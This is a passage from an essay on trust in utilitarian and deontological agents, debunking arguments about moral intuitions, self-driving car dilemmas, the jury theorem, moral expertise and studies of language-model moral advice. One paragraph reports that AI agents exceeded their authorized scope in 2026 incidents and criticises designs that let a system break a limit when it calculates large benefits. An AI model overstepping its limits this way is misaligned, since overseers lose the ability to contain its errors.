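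An earlier study by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets (2017) had a more mixed result, according to Capraro and colleagues. Deontologists were no more trustworthy in a trust game, but they cooperated more in a public goods game, in which four players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. Both games were hypothetical, so being generous cost nothing. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this study as a successful replication of Everett and colleagues. The study did replicate the finding that people trust deontologists more, but its evidence on whether they are right to is mixed. Capraro and colleagues also ran a pilot with real strangers, using a prisoner's dilemma, another cooperation game, and found no significant difference.

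Surveys give the distrust some support. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed sacrificing one person for many were less averse to harming others in everyday situations and scored higher on antisocial traits. But this applies to only one part of utilitarianism. Myers and Everett report that people who endorse another part, helping strangers impartially, score lower than others on measures of psychopathy. A person who would push the stranger and a person who gives most of her salary to famine relief may both be applying utilitarian principles, but it would be a mistake to judge their characters alike.

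Deontological answers can also be insincere. Myers and Everett cite evidence that people choose them to seem warmer. If people trust those who give deontological answers, untrustworthy people have a reason to give them too, and the more who do so, the weaker these answers become as evidence of trustworthiness.

For dealings between strangers, the ratio is probably close to 1, though it may be somewhat higher for cooperation in groups. That would justify slightly lower trust in someone who would push the stranger, but a much smaller drop than participants' ratings showed. The games did not test loyalty to friends and family, where a consequentialist might well be a worse partner because he gives their interests no special weight. His answer may therefore be better evidence of how he would treat friends and family than of how he would treat strangers.

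### Whether the signal carries over to machines

A person's moral answers and conduct have common causes, such as upbringing and an emotional aversion to harming people, so one could be evidence of the other. Whether a machine's answers and conduct are linked depends on how its developers built it. A company could train a language model to say that pushing the stranger is wrong without changing how the model handles customers' private data.

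Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, make a similar point about intelligence. There may be reasons to expect intelligent people to be more moral, but those reasons need not apply to machines, which behave well largely because developers trained them to. Myers and Everett's participants nevertheless tended to infer that more intelligent machines would be more moral. Inferring a machine's trustworthiness from its answers requires the same caution.

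Nobody has measured the ratio for machines. If nearly all AI systems gave utilitarian answers, whether they were trustworthy or not, the ratio would be close to 1 and a utilitarian answer should barely reduce trust in a system. Participants in Myers and Everett's second study penalized utilitarian advice less when it came from a machine, perhaps because they expected machines to give it. The ratio could also change once companies learned which answers customers like, since a careless company could train its product to give deontological answers as easily as a careful one could.

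The machine's role matters too. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people see those who make deontological judgments as warm and those who make utilitarian judgments as competent. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 2,086 participants on how people choose partners who endorse either harming one person for the greater good or helping everyone impartially. As Myers and Everett summarize the results, people thought that someone who favoured impartial help would make a worse friend but a better political leader. An algorithm that allocates kidneys is closer to a public official than to a friend. Impartiality is part of what patients need from it, so whom people want as a partner is weak evidence about how to design it.

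The signaling argument matters least when a machine follows a fixed rule that its maker has published. People judge a partner by his answers to moral dilemmas because they cannot see how he will decide. If a car's published rule is to minimize expected deaths, its owner does not have to guess how it will behave, because anyone can test the rule on thousands of simulated accidents. She may still object that the rule is wrong or that nobody asked her, but those are different arguments.

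A person deciding whether to trust an agent may also be treated no worse by one that follows a rule of sacrificing one person to save more. Six people are at risk in the footbridge dilemma. If she were equally likely to be any of them, she would have a five in six chance of surviving under a rule that sacrifices the stranger and a one in six chance under a rule that refuses. So if everyone faces the same risks, an agent's willingness to sacrifice one person does not in itself show that it is less committed to her. In real life, the risks may be unequal. Someone who drives alone every day on a road crowded with pedestrians will nearly always be in the smaller group, so she has a reason to be wary of a car that minimizes deaths.

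In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*) found that consumers rated AI systems above humans in the job of upholding moral rules that people had already set. They argue that this is because people suspect humans, but not machines, of ulterior motives. People may therefore object less to machines having a role in moral matters than to machines exercising discretion.

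Publishing a system's principles helps less when the system learns its behaviour from training, because it may not follow them. Its answers to moral dilemmas are only weak evidence that it will. Distrust of such a system can be reasonable, but the same reason would apply equally to a system with deontological principles. The remedy is to test how the system behaves in situations like those it will face.

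AI agents exceeded their authorized scope in several incidents in 2026. These incidents are a reason for caution about systems that pursue goals, but they are not much evidence against consequentialist rules. A consequentialist rule counts the harm to everyone affected, whereas an agent that oversteps its limits to finish a task may be considering only the task. An agent told to enforce every parking regulation in a city could overstep its limits in the same way, although its instructions are not consequentialist. However, the incidents are evidence against one kind of consequentialist design, in which the system may decide for itself to break a limit whenever it calculates that the benefits are large enough. If such a system miscalculates, it can override the limit that was supposed to contain the error.

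## Arguments that these intuitions are unreliable

A person may accept that someone who would push the stranger off the footbridge could make a good business partner, and still think it wrong to push him. Her evidence is that pushing him seems wrong to her, as it does to most people who hear the story. Some philosophers reply that this isn't evidence, because whatever makes the act seem wrong has nothing to do with whether it is wrong.

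A reply of this kind is a *debunking argument*. SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a set of university course notes, lists its premises, which come to this:

1. Some process causes a person to hold a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth about the subject of the belief.
3. Anyone who holds a belief because of a process that does not track the truth is not justified in holding it.

Debunking a belief removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at nine because he dreamt it. He would have had the dream whatever time the train left, so his belief is unjustified, but it may still be true. He can get better evidence by checking the timetable.

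### Singer's evolutionary argument

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) proposes that natural selection explains why people react differently to pushing a stranger off a bridge and diverting a trolley. For most of their history, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. Singer thinks humans evolved an immediate emotional reaction to this kind of violence. The thought of pushing the stranger sets off the reaction. The thought of diverting the trolley does not, because killing that way became possible only in the last century or two, too recently for evolution to have shaped our feelings about it. Singer argues that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so people's different feelings about pushing and diverting are no reason to think that one is worse.

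Singer also has evidence that people's feelings often come before their reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, used two kinds of contraception and felt closer afterwards. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They then offered reasons the story had ruled out, such as the danger of inbreeding, and many finally said they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most people can't state the rules of their own grammar either, yet they still notice when a sentence breaks one.

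Singer attacks the method of reflective equilibrium. He argues that if our judgments are leftovers from evolution, agreeing with them does not count in a theory's favor. He does not think that evolution tells us what is right, and he criticizes people who do. Defenders of the method can answer that it allows people to discard any judgment whose cause discredits it. Singer replies that a method this flexible is close to empty. That seems too harsh, since people who use it would still have to show what is wrong with the cause of each judgment they discard.

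### Greene's experiments

Singer's evidence about the footbridge came from Joshua Greene. According to Greene's *dual-process* hypothesis, two kinds of mental process compete to produce moral judgments. Quick, emotional processes produce typically deontological judgments, such as that pushing the stranger is wrong. Slower, calculating processes produce typically consequentialist ones, such as that the driver should divert the trolley. Berker (2009) closely examined the evidence for this hypothesis in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*.

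Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they answered about 60 questions. A third were "personal" moral dilemmas, a third were "impersonal" ones and a third had no moral content, such as which way to drive a turnip harvester. A dilemma was personal if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely deflect an existing threat. Nine people took part in each of the first two experiments, and a later one added 32 more. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that neuroscientists link with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions they link with reasoning.

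Greene also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would take longer to answer, because they would have to overcome their feelings first. They took 6.8 seconds on average, against 5.0 for people who disapproved. Singer relied on this result when he suggested that reasoning had led some people to reject their first reaction. However, the personal dilemmas included one in which an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly said no to questions like that, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team excluded these questions, they found no reliable difference. Another group of researchers reanalyzed the data in 2009 and also concluded that the prediction had failed.

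The other results are mixed. A distracting task slowed people's consequentialist answers and not their deontological ones, as Greene expected, but it did not make consequentialist answers less common. Patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion gave more consequentialist answers than other people, but critics pointed out that the damage extended to a region involved in reasoning. In one region that neuroscientists associate with emotion, more activity predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. Berker still thinks something like the dual-process hypothesis may well be true.

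Greene gave up his definition of a personal dilemma after Frances Kamm, a deontologist, described a case that challenged it. Five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path, and the only way to save them is to turn it, crushing a bystander. Turning it is personal by Greene's definition, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. In 2009 Greene and his colleagues proposed instead that people object to harm inflicted intentionally and by *personal force*, meaning force from the agent's own muscles. That would explain why people object less to dropping the stranger through a trapdoor than to pushing him.

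Berker doubts that the experiment isolated the effect of muscular force. Participants who did not accept that the five were certain to survive were more likely to condemn the killing, so some of the disagreement was about facts. The researchers also did not test obvious alternatives, such as forcing the stranger off the bridge at knifepoint. Greene found that a majority accept the trapdoor killing, but slightly fewer than half of Capraro and colleagues' participants did. Personal force may well affect how people judge the footbridge case, but it can't be the whole source of deontological judgments, which include judgments against lying and breaking promises.

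### What the brain scans add

Berker's main objection would apply even if all the experiments had gone as Greene hoped. He considers several ways of getting from the brain scans to the conclusion that deontological intuitions deserve no weight. One is to say that emotions are unreliable, but many philosophers regard emotions as a way of noticing what matters, and someone who disagrees has to say why. Another is to call the emotional processes shortcuts, like the rules of thumb that mislead people about probability. But psychologists can show that those rules give wrong answers because they know the right ones, and in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are.

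The better argument, which Berker finds in both Greene and Singer, is that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as whether a killing is close up. This argument doesn't depend on the brain scans, and would be just as strong if the intuitions involved no emotion, because it rests on the judgment that closeness is morally irrelevant, which scans can't confirm. A deontologist can make the same kind of complaint. She might say that consequentialist thinking ignores the fact that the five people and the one are separate individuals, which is relevant because it means the gain to the five does not compensate the one.

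Berker is right about the scans, and Singer himself accepts that the data prove nothing without a moral argument. But experiments on behaviour can still help people find out what drives their judgments. Suppose a woman says she objects to pushing the stranger because it uses him as a means, and then finds she has no objection to the trapdoor, which uses him in the same way. She has learned that her stated reason was not what moved her, which would have been hard to learn by thinking about the footbridge alone. She still has to decide whether pushing him by hand makes a moral difference.

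### Debunking too much

Guy Kahane objects that arguments like Singer's also count against beliefs Singer wants to keep. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), he points out that such arguments presuppose *objectivism*, the view that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. If moral truths depended on our deepest attitudes, having evolved would not be a defect in those attitudes, since there would be no independent truth for them to miss.

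Objectivism has its own difficulty, because natural selection has probably influenced all our values. From this, the philosopher Richard Joyce concludes that none of our moral judgments is justified, and the philosopher Sharon Street concludes that none of our judgments about value would be justified if objectivism were true. Kahane argues that nobody can consistently use evolution to discredit a few selected moral beliefs while ignoring these broader arguments.

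Singer defends his view by arguing that some moral beliefs do not come from evolution. Natural selection gave humans little concern for strangers as such, so he thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is more like a rational insight. Berker finds this hard to believe. The judgment has two parts, that a death is bad and that deaths count equally whoever dies. Singer may be right that evolution did not produce the belief in equality, but it could easily have led creatures to regard death and pain as bad, and utilitarianism depends on that belief too. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, pressed this point against a later argument by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. He argued that if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that we should favour ourselves and our families, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad.

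Singer suggests that many people oppose suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had shaped for nearly two thousand years. Philosophers' intuitions have causes too. A philosopher may like utilitarianism because an admired teacher did, or because people who enjoy simple theories are more likely to take up philosophy. If having a cause were enough to discredit a belief, nobody would be justified in believing anything.

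An evolutionary explanation of an intuition is not enough to debunk it, because the second premise requires that the cause does not track the truth. Humans probably evolved the ability to count, but selection favoured accurate counting, since an ancestor who saw three wolves enter a wood and two come out would have been in danger if he concluded that the wood was empty. A debunker has to show, for each moral intuition, that people would have had it whether or not it was true. He has a good case against a feeling that depends on whether the killer used his hands, but Singer's account of evolution in small groups gives almost no reason to doubt that a lender should not count an applicant's race against her.

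### Intuitions about particular cases

One can distrust people's answers about crashes without relying on evolution or neuroscience. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, starts from three beliefs that cannot all be true. People think that diverting the trolley is permissible, that pushing the stranger is impermissible, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two acts.

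"Optimists" try to resolve the contradiction by finding a relevant difference between the cases. They need a principle that matches people's answers and is independently plausible, since one that depended on the victim's hair colour would discredit those answers. Philosophers have looked for decades without agreeing on one. Königs finds it especially hard to imagine why it would be wrong to push the stranger but permissible to drop him through a trapdoor. He therefore defends a "pessimistic" solution, according to which our intuitions about these cases respond erratically to things that don't matter. Since self-driving car crashes closely resemble trolley cases, he concludes that machine ethicists should ignore intuitions about particular crashes, or at least heavily discount them.

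Königs argues for relying on general moral judgments rather than judgments about particular crashes. His examples include that it is worse to kill many people than few, that killing is worse than injuring, and that people in cars should not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. He also thinks it is more acceptable to kill someone who has chosen to take part in traffic than someone sitting at a pavement café. Because the Moral Machine collected judgments about particular crashes, he doubts that its results have much moral relevance.

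Königs considers the objection that people judge trolley cases poorly because the cases are too simple, and might judge realistic crashes better. He replies that realism mostly adds risk and uncertainty, which people handle badly. Another objection is that general judgments may just summarize many judgments about cases. He answers that even if they do, only a small fraction of those cases would involve sacrificing one person for others, so the unreliable judgments would have little influence.

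Some of the Moral Machine evidence supports the view that these intuitions are unreliable. Visitors favored executives over homeless people in individual crash scenarios, but not when they used a slider to set a general preference. Most people would regard the slider answer as the better one.

But making general judgments also requires considering cases. Königs admits that principles conflict and that it takes skill to apply them. A designer who accepts both that fewer deaths are better and that drivers should not shift risk onto cyclists still has to decide how many extra deaths would be too many to accept for the sake of protecting cyclists, and it's hard to see how she could do so without considering examples. People can also miss something when they judge in general terms. With England's exam grades, it was the individual results that made people see the unfairness to bright students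 at weak schools. Königs can accept this, because he limits his conclusion to dilemmas like the trolley problem and allows that intuitions about very different subjects may be quite trustworthy. His argument applies to how a car should crash, and perhaps to how a hospital should ration ventilators, but not to how an algorithm should grade students or approve loans.

### Biases about machines

How researchers present a vehicle crash also changes people's answers. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked 807 Americans whether a car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. They asked some participants to imagine being the passenger, some the pedestrian and others an observer. Half of the participants had five seconds to answer and half had 30.

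| Condition | Share who would sacrifice the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Five seconds to answer | 21.5% |
| Thirty seconds to answer | 36.5% |
| Imagining being the pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Imagining being the passenger | 32.4% |
| Observing | 30.7% |

The effects of time and perspective appeared again in the next three studies. One of these studies reversed the car's default path, so that the car would kill the passenger unless it swerved, but this made no detectable difference.

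The effect of perspective is a clear bias. A car's program should not depend on which victim the person answering happens to have in mind, and researchers can reduce the bias by asking people to judge as observers. The effect of time is harder to interpret. Longer thought may have improved people's answers, but it may also have let them think of excuses for protecting the passenger. The comparison is also flawed because Frank and colleagues excluded the quarter of participants who answered too slowly in the short condition or too quickly in the long one, and people who obey a five-second limit may differ from people who don't. Since nobody judged a human driver in the same crash, these biases may have nothing to do with the driver being a machine.

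Myers and Everett compared machines with humans and found that people trusted AI advisors less. This could be a bias against machines, or it could be a reasonable response to a real difference, for example that a human expert can lose her job for bad advice. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people do not distrust machines in every moral role.

Safety standards raise the same difficulty. Imagine a country where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 500. If the public refuses to allow the cars until they would kill only 100, each year of waiting means 500 more deaths. A critic could say that people demand more of the cars only because the cars are unfamiliar. If so, the demand is open to debunking, because people would make it of any new technology, however safe. But people might instead object that one software fault could affect every car on the same day,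 whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately, or that the 500 victims might include many pedestrians who had been fairly safe before. To dismiss the demand, a critic has to find out which of these reasons people have.

### Emotions as a guide to risk

Sabine Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that experts tend to overlook such reasons. She draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that the public and experts gave similar estimates of how many people various technologies kill each year, but disagreed about how risky the technologies were. Experts mostly meant expected deaths by "risk", but the public also considered whether people had chosen the risk, whether those who bore it also benefited, and whether it could lead to a single catastrophe. Moral philosophers raise the same points against judging a policy only by its total costs and benefits.

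Roeser thinks the public notices these things because of its emotions. Indignation draws attention to unfairness, and sympathy to the people who will be hurt. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had dulled their emotions. They did as well on IQ tests as before and still knew in the abstract that it is wrong to lie or steal, but they behaved inconsiderately and took reckless risks in a gambling experiment. Roeser therefore rejects Greene and Singer's inference that deontological judgments are unreliable because they are emotional. She thinks their emotional character points instead to the limits of utilitarianism.

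The patients are good evidence that people need emotions to make sound practical decisions, but not that any particular emotion is accurate. Drivers need their eyes, for example, but can still misjudge distances at night. Roeser's defence answers the claim that a judgment is suspect because it is emotional, but not the better argument that Berker identified, because an emotion that depends on something irrelevant is unreliable however useful emotions are in general.

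Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, especially fear and disgust, which may reflect phobias or false beliefs. Fear of flying, for example, often persists despite ample evidence that planes are safe. But she wouldn't dismiss these emotions altogether. Scientists worry more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, probably because they know more. Her test is whether an emotion persists after people learn the facts and reflect, which includes trying to imagine other people's situations. This is close to the test for a considered judgment.

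She describes a Dutch dispute in which nobody applied such a test. The government planned to store carbon dioxide underground at Barendrecht. Experts told residents that there was no risk and treated their worries as irrational. After strong protests, the government moved the plan to the less populated province of Groningen. People there also objected, and politicians dropped the plan before any real debate. Neither the experts nor the politicians asked whether the residents had a point.

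### Which intuitions are left

Greene and Singer's argument is strongest against the intuition that killing someone with one's hands is worse than killing them by flipping a switch. That intuition has little to do with AI decision-makers, because a self-driving car uses no muscular force and the engineer who programs it never touches the victim. If people still object to a car that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, personal force cannot be the reason, and anyone who wants to debunk the objection will have to find another cause.

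Königs's argument applies more broadly, to any quick verdict on who should die in a particular crash. It should make designers wary of survey results that favour saving one kind of person over another, such as executives over homeless people. It does not apply to general convictions, such as that nobody should be made to carry a risk for someone else's convenience, or that somebody should have to answer for a machine's mistakes. Much of the public's distrust of consequentialist machines rests on such convictions. They might still be wrong, but a critic would have to argue against them directly, as Singer does when he argues that one person's good matters no more than another's.

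The wish to own a car that protects its passengers seems the easiest preference to debunk. People would want such a car whether or not it was morally right to build one, so their wanting it is no evidence that it is right. Self-interest may also explain their opposition to a law requiring every car to minimize deaths. Surveying people who never travel by car could test this. If they object as often as drivers do, self-interest does not explain the objection.

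## Public judgment against moral expertise

Suppose a designer has set aside every intuition that depends on something irrelevant, such as whether a killer uses his hands. She still has to decide how much a kidney-allocation program should favour a child over an adult who has waited longer. She could ask the public or people who have studied such questions for years. If the choice has a right answer, it matters which group is more likely to find it.

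### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for asking many people is mathematical. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains its assumptions, which come to this:

1. The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct.
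2. Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
3. The voters are right or wrong independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If all three hold, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is right less often than any single voter.

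People can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Voters who cast secret ballots may have read the same misleading article. Suppose the evidence everybody shares is good three quarters of the time, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 30% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading, so its accuracy levels off at 75% as more people vote.

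| Number of voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but misled together a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.2% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,000,001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 75% |

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result. However many people vote, the majority's chance of being right is at most the chance that the voters' shared circumstances help them, plus half the chance that those circumstances neither help nor mislead them.

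The size of the Moral Machine's sample is little evidence that its visitors were right. They all saw the same kind of picture, and none could choose to have the car treat both groups equally. If that format pushed people towards a wrong answer, four million visitors would arrive at it more reliably than forty. A larger sample also wouldn't remove the bias that Frank and colleagues found if most people imagine themselves as passengers when they think about a crash.

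The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. Critics of epistemic arguments for democracy doubt that moral questions have one, but the requirement can be met even if moral truths depend on a society's deepest convictions, because a voter can be mistaken about what those convictions imply. The more practical problem is that voters may be answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a presidential election, some people may vote for whoever would best promote the public good and others for whoever would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, someone asked what a self-driving car should do may answer with what is right, what the law probably requires, or what she would like her own car to do.

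### Diversity and ability

*Epistemic democracy* is the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to reach correct answers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, one of its main defenders, argues that a large and varied group will usually reason better than a small group of the ablest people, because its members notice different things. Five professors of ethics might approve a rule for how long a self-driving car waits at a crossing without realizing that it gives a wheelchair user too little time. A wheelchair user in the group would quickly point this out.

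Landemore draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people search for the best solution to a hard problem by improving on one another's attempts. Under certain conditions, a group picked at random outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places.

One of the model's demanding conditions is that everyone in the group can tell when one solution is better than another. That is often true in engineering, where people can agree that a lighter bridge is better if it carries the same load. But in an ethical tradeoff, people disagree about which solution is better. Giving children more priority for kidneys looks like an improvement to some people and a step backwards to others. A varied group will still raise more considerations, but the model does not guarantee that the group will weigh them correctly.

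The arithmetic of the jury theorem doesn't settle the dispute either. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Matching that takes about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. But if the experts all trained in the same tradition and always agree, they are right only 80% of the time, which about 17 such voters could match. Voters who are misled together a quarter of the time are right at most 75% of the time, so no number of them can match even one of these experts. A group benefits when its members make different mistakes, but even very different people may share a mistake.

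### The case for moral experts

Singer has argued that some people are moral experts. Someone who knows the main moral concepts and arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think about them, should reach the right conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan partly agree in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. They think that training lets ethicists think more deeply about the ethics of algorithms and justify their conclusions, whereas laypeople's intuitions are often uninformed. But they think ethicists' initial intuitions may be no better than anyone else's.

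Some evidence supports that doubt. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas, including trolley cases, to professional philosophers and to other people in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everybody else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The effect on principles is a problem for Königs, who hopes that general judgments are safer to rely on than verdicts about particular crashes.

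Experts also disagree, which limits how accurate they can be. If two ethicists answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40% of them, one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 40%, so their average accuracy cannot be above 80%. Consequentialists and deontologists have disagreed for decades about whether to push the stranger off the footbridge, and a panel's verdict would depend mainly on who was on it.

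The rules that specialists write for real systems vary too. Bonnefon and colleagues compare two American programs that matched kidney donors with patients, as they stood before 2016. One gave a 17-year-old patient two priority points for being a child and gave another patient three for being at the donor's transplant centre. The other gave 100 and 25 points respectively. Some of the difference may reflect how each program worked, but both can hardly have been right about how much childhood matters compared with distance.

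The worst difficulty is identifying the experts. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no agreed list of moral answers on which to test an ethicist. A doctorate shows that she knows the arguments, which is useful, but not that she draws the right conclusions from them. An official who chooses the panel can therefore heavily influence its answer. We can't identify the experts by public confidence either. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. The respondents may have been right about who has a conflict of interest, but lacking one doesn't give an expert moral insight.

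### Deference and authority

Even if we could find moral experts, many philosophers would object to simply taking their word. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so. This seems odd, though believing a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter does not. Some philosophers explain the oddity by saying that a person who defers doesn't grow morally or contribute to her moral community, and others by saying that she is inauthentic or lacks virtue.

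These objections concern how someone conducts her own moral life, so they have less force against a hospital that adopts an ethics committee's rule for allocating kidneys. Nobody expects the hospital to grow as a moral agent, and patients mostly need the rule to be right. But the hospital owes them a better explanation than "the committee said so." It can rely on the committee to find the arguments, as long as its staff and the patients can then examine them.

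Being right also doesn't entitle someone to decide for others. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to choose his dinner. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point about politics. He grants that some citizens may be better judges than others, but he rejects rule by the best judges because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are, and the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. So even if an ethicist has the right rule for self-driving cars, she needs a further argument to show that she may impose it. Estlund's objection doesn't show that the majority is right, and it still allows the ethicist to give advice and voters to elect officials who take it.

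### Where the public and the experts differ

Visitors to the Moral Machine website, asked whom a self-driving car should spare, strongly preferred the young, while the German ethics commission prohibited any distinction based on age. Awad and colleagues, who compared the two, note that both would sacrifice animals to save people. They think the tradeoffs should be settled by policy experts rather than by a referendum, but that the experts need to know where the public disagrees so they can justify their choice to the public.

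Part of the gap between public and expert views on age may come from the Moral Machine's format, because the preference for sparing the young depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The results therefore don't show that the public has thought about age and rejected the experts' view.

Sentencing software shows more clearly what experts can contribute. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the program made different mistakes about black and white defendants. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 38% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 18% of the white defendants who did not. Most people would call that unfair, but few of them know that removing this difference would create another one.

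Suppose a program labels defendants "high risk" or "low risk", and that 60% of those labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk will reoffend, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 will reoffend, the program must label 75 as high risk, and 30 of those will not reoffend. In a group of 100 of whom 30 will reoffend, it must label 25 as high risk, and 10 of those will not. So among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels 30 of 50 (60%) in the first group and 10 of 70 (14%) in the second. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never errs, it cannot be fair both in what its labels mean for each group and in how often it makes these mistakes.

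Someone who votes on the program without knowing this is voting for something impossible. An expert can prove to her that it is impossible, but the proof doesn't determine which kind of fairness should be given up, and a statistician has no special claim to decide that.

### When people prefer a machine's advice

Some researchers have tested whether language models could be the moral experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. Some of the advice came from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist", and some from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants did not know that any of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings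 for nuance did not differ significantly.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) repeated the comparison with an older model, GPT-4, and a more varied set of judges. It used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. The judges included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts in ethical decision-making (academics and clergy). People who rated one piece of advice at a time found the model's and Appiah's about equally useful. Among those who compared the two directly, online participants chose the model's advice 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%. Only the online participants' result differed reliably from an even split, and only 11 of the experts took part in that comparison.

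A high rating is evidence of good moral advice only if the raters can recognize good advice. They may be able to, since following a good argument is easier than thinking of one, but they may also be responding to style. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with ones written by undergraduates, and also rated the model's higher. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to the model's writing style. Meincke and colleagues tried to remove the stylistic advantage by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

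Even if style explains none of the preference, people may rate advice highly because it matches what they already think. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The system would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and people who shared that belief would mark its wrong answers correct.

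Landes and colleagues' experiments suggest that people aren't very discriminating about moral advice. In one, 189 people in Britain read about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. In another, 490 people first consulted a system set up to give either sensible advice or nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance for a group project with lazy members. The system's later advice about a dilemma was equally persuasive in both cases. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons,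 although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

It would therefore be a mistake to let a model set the rules for a kidney program just because people prefer its advice to Appiah's. Its arguments may still be good, and we can find out by examining them.

### Citizens' assemblies

Surveys usually ask people about a question before they have looked into it, so it is hardly fair to compare their answers with those of experts who have. Citizens' assemblies try to correct this. The organizers choose members partly by lot, give them information, and have them discuss the question before they make recommendations. In terms of the jury theorem, discussion makes the members' mistakes more alike, because they come to share their evidence, but it also gives each of them more evidence.

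An assembly on AI met over four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organizers chose 40 participants by a weighted draw. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university-level education and less likely to be on the political right. The draw partly corrected for this, but not for whatever else makes people willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

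Before the assembly, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 63% were very concerned that it might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 participants finished with 20 proposals and a general message, in which they opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and called for limits on its "autonomous decision-making capacity". At least in this group, then, people still distrusted AI decision-makers after thinking about them. But a joint statement doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds, or in which direction.

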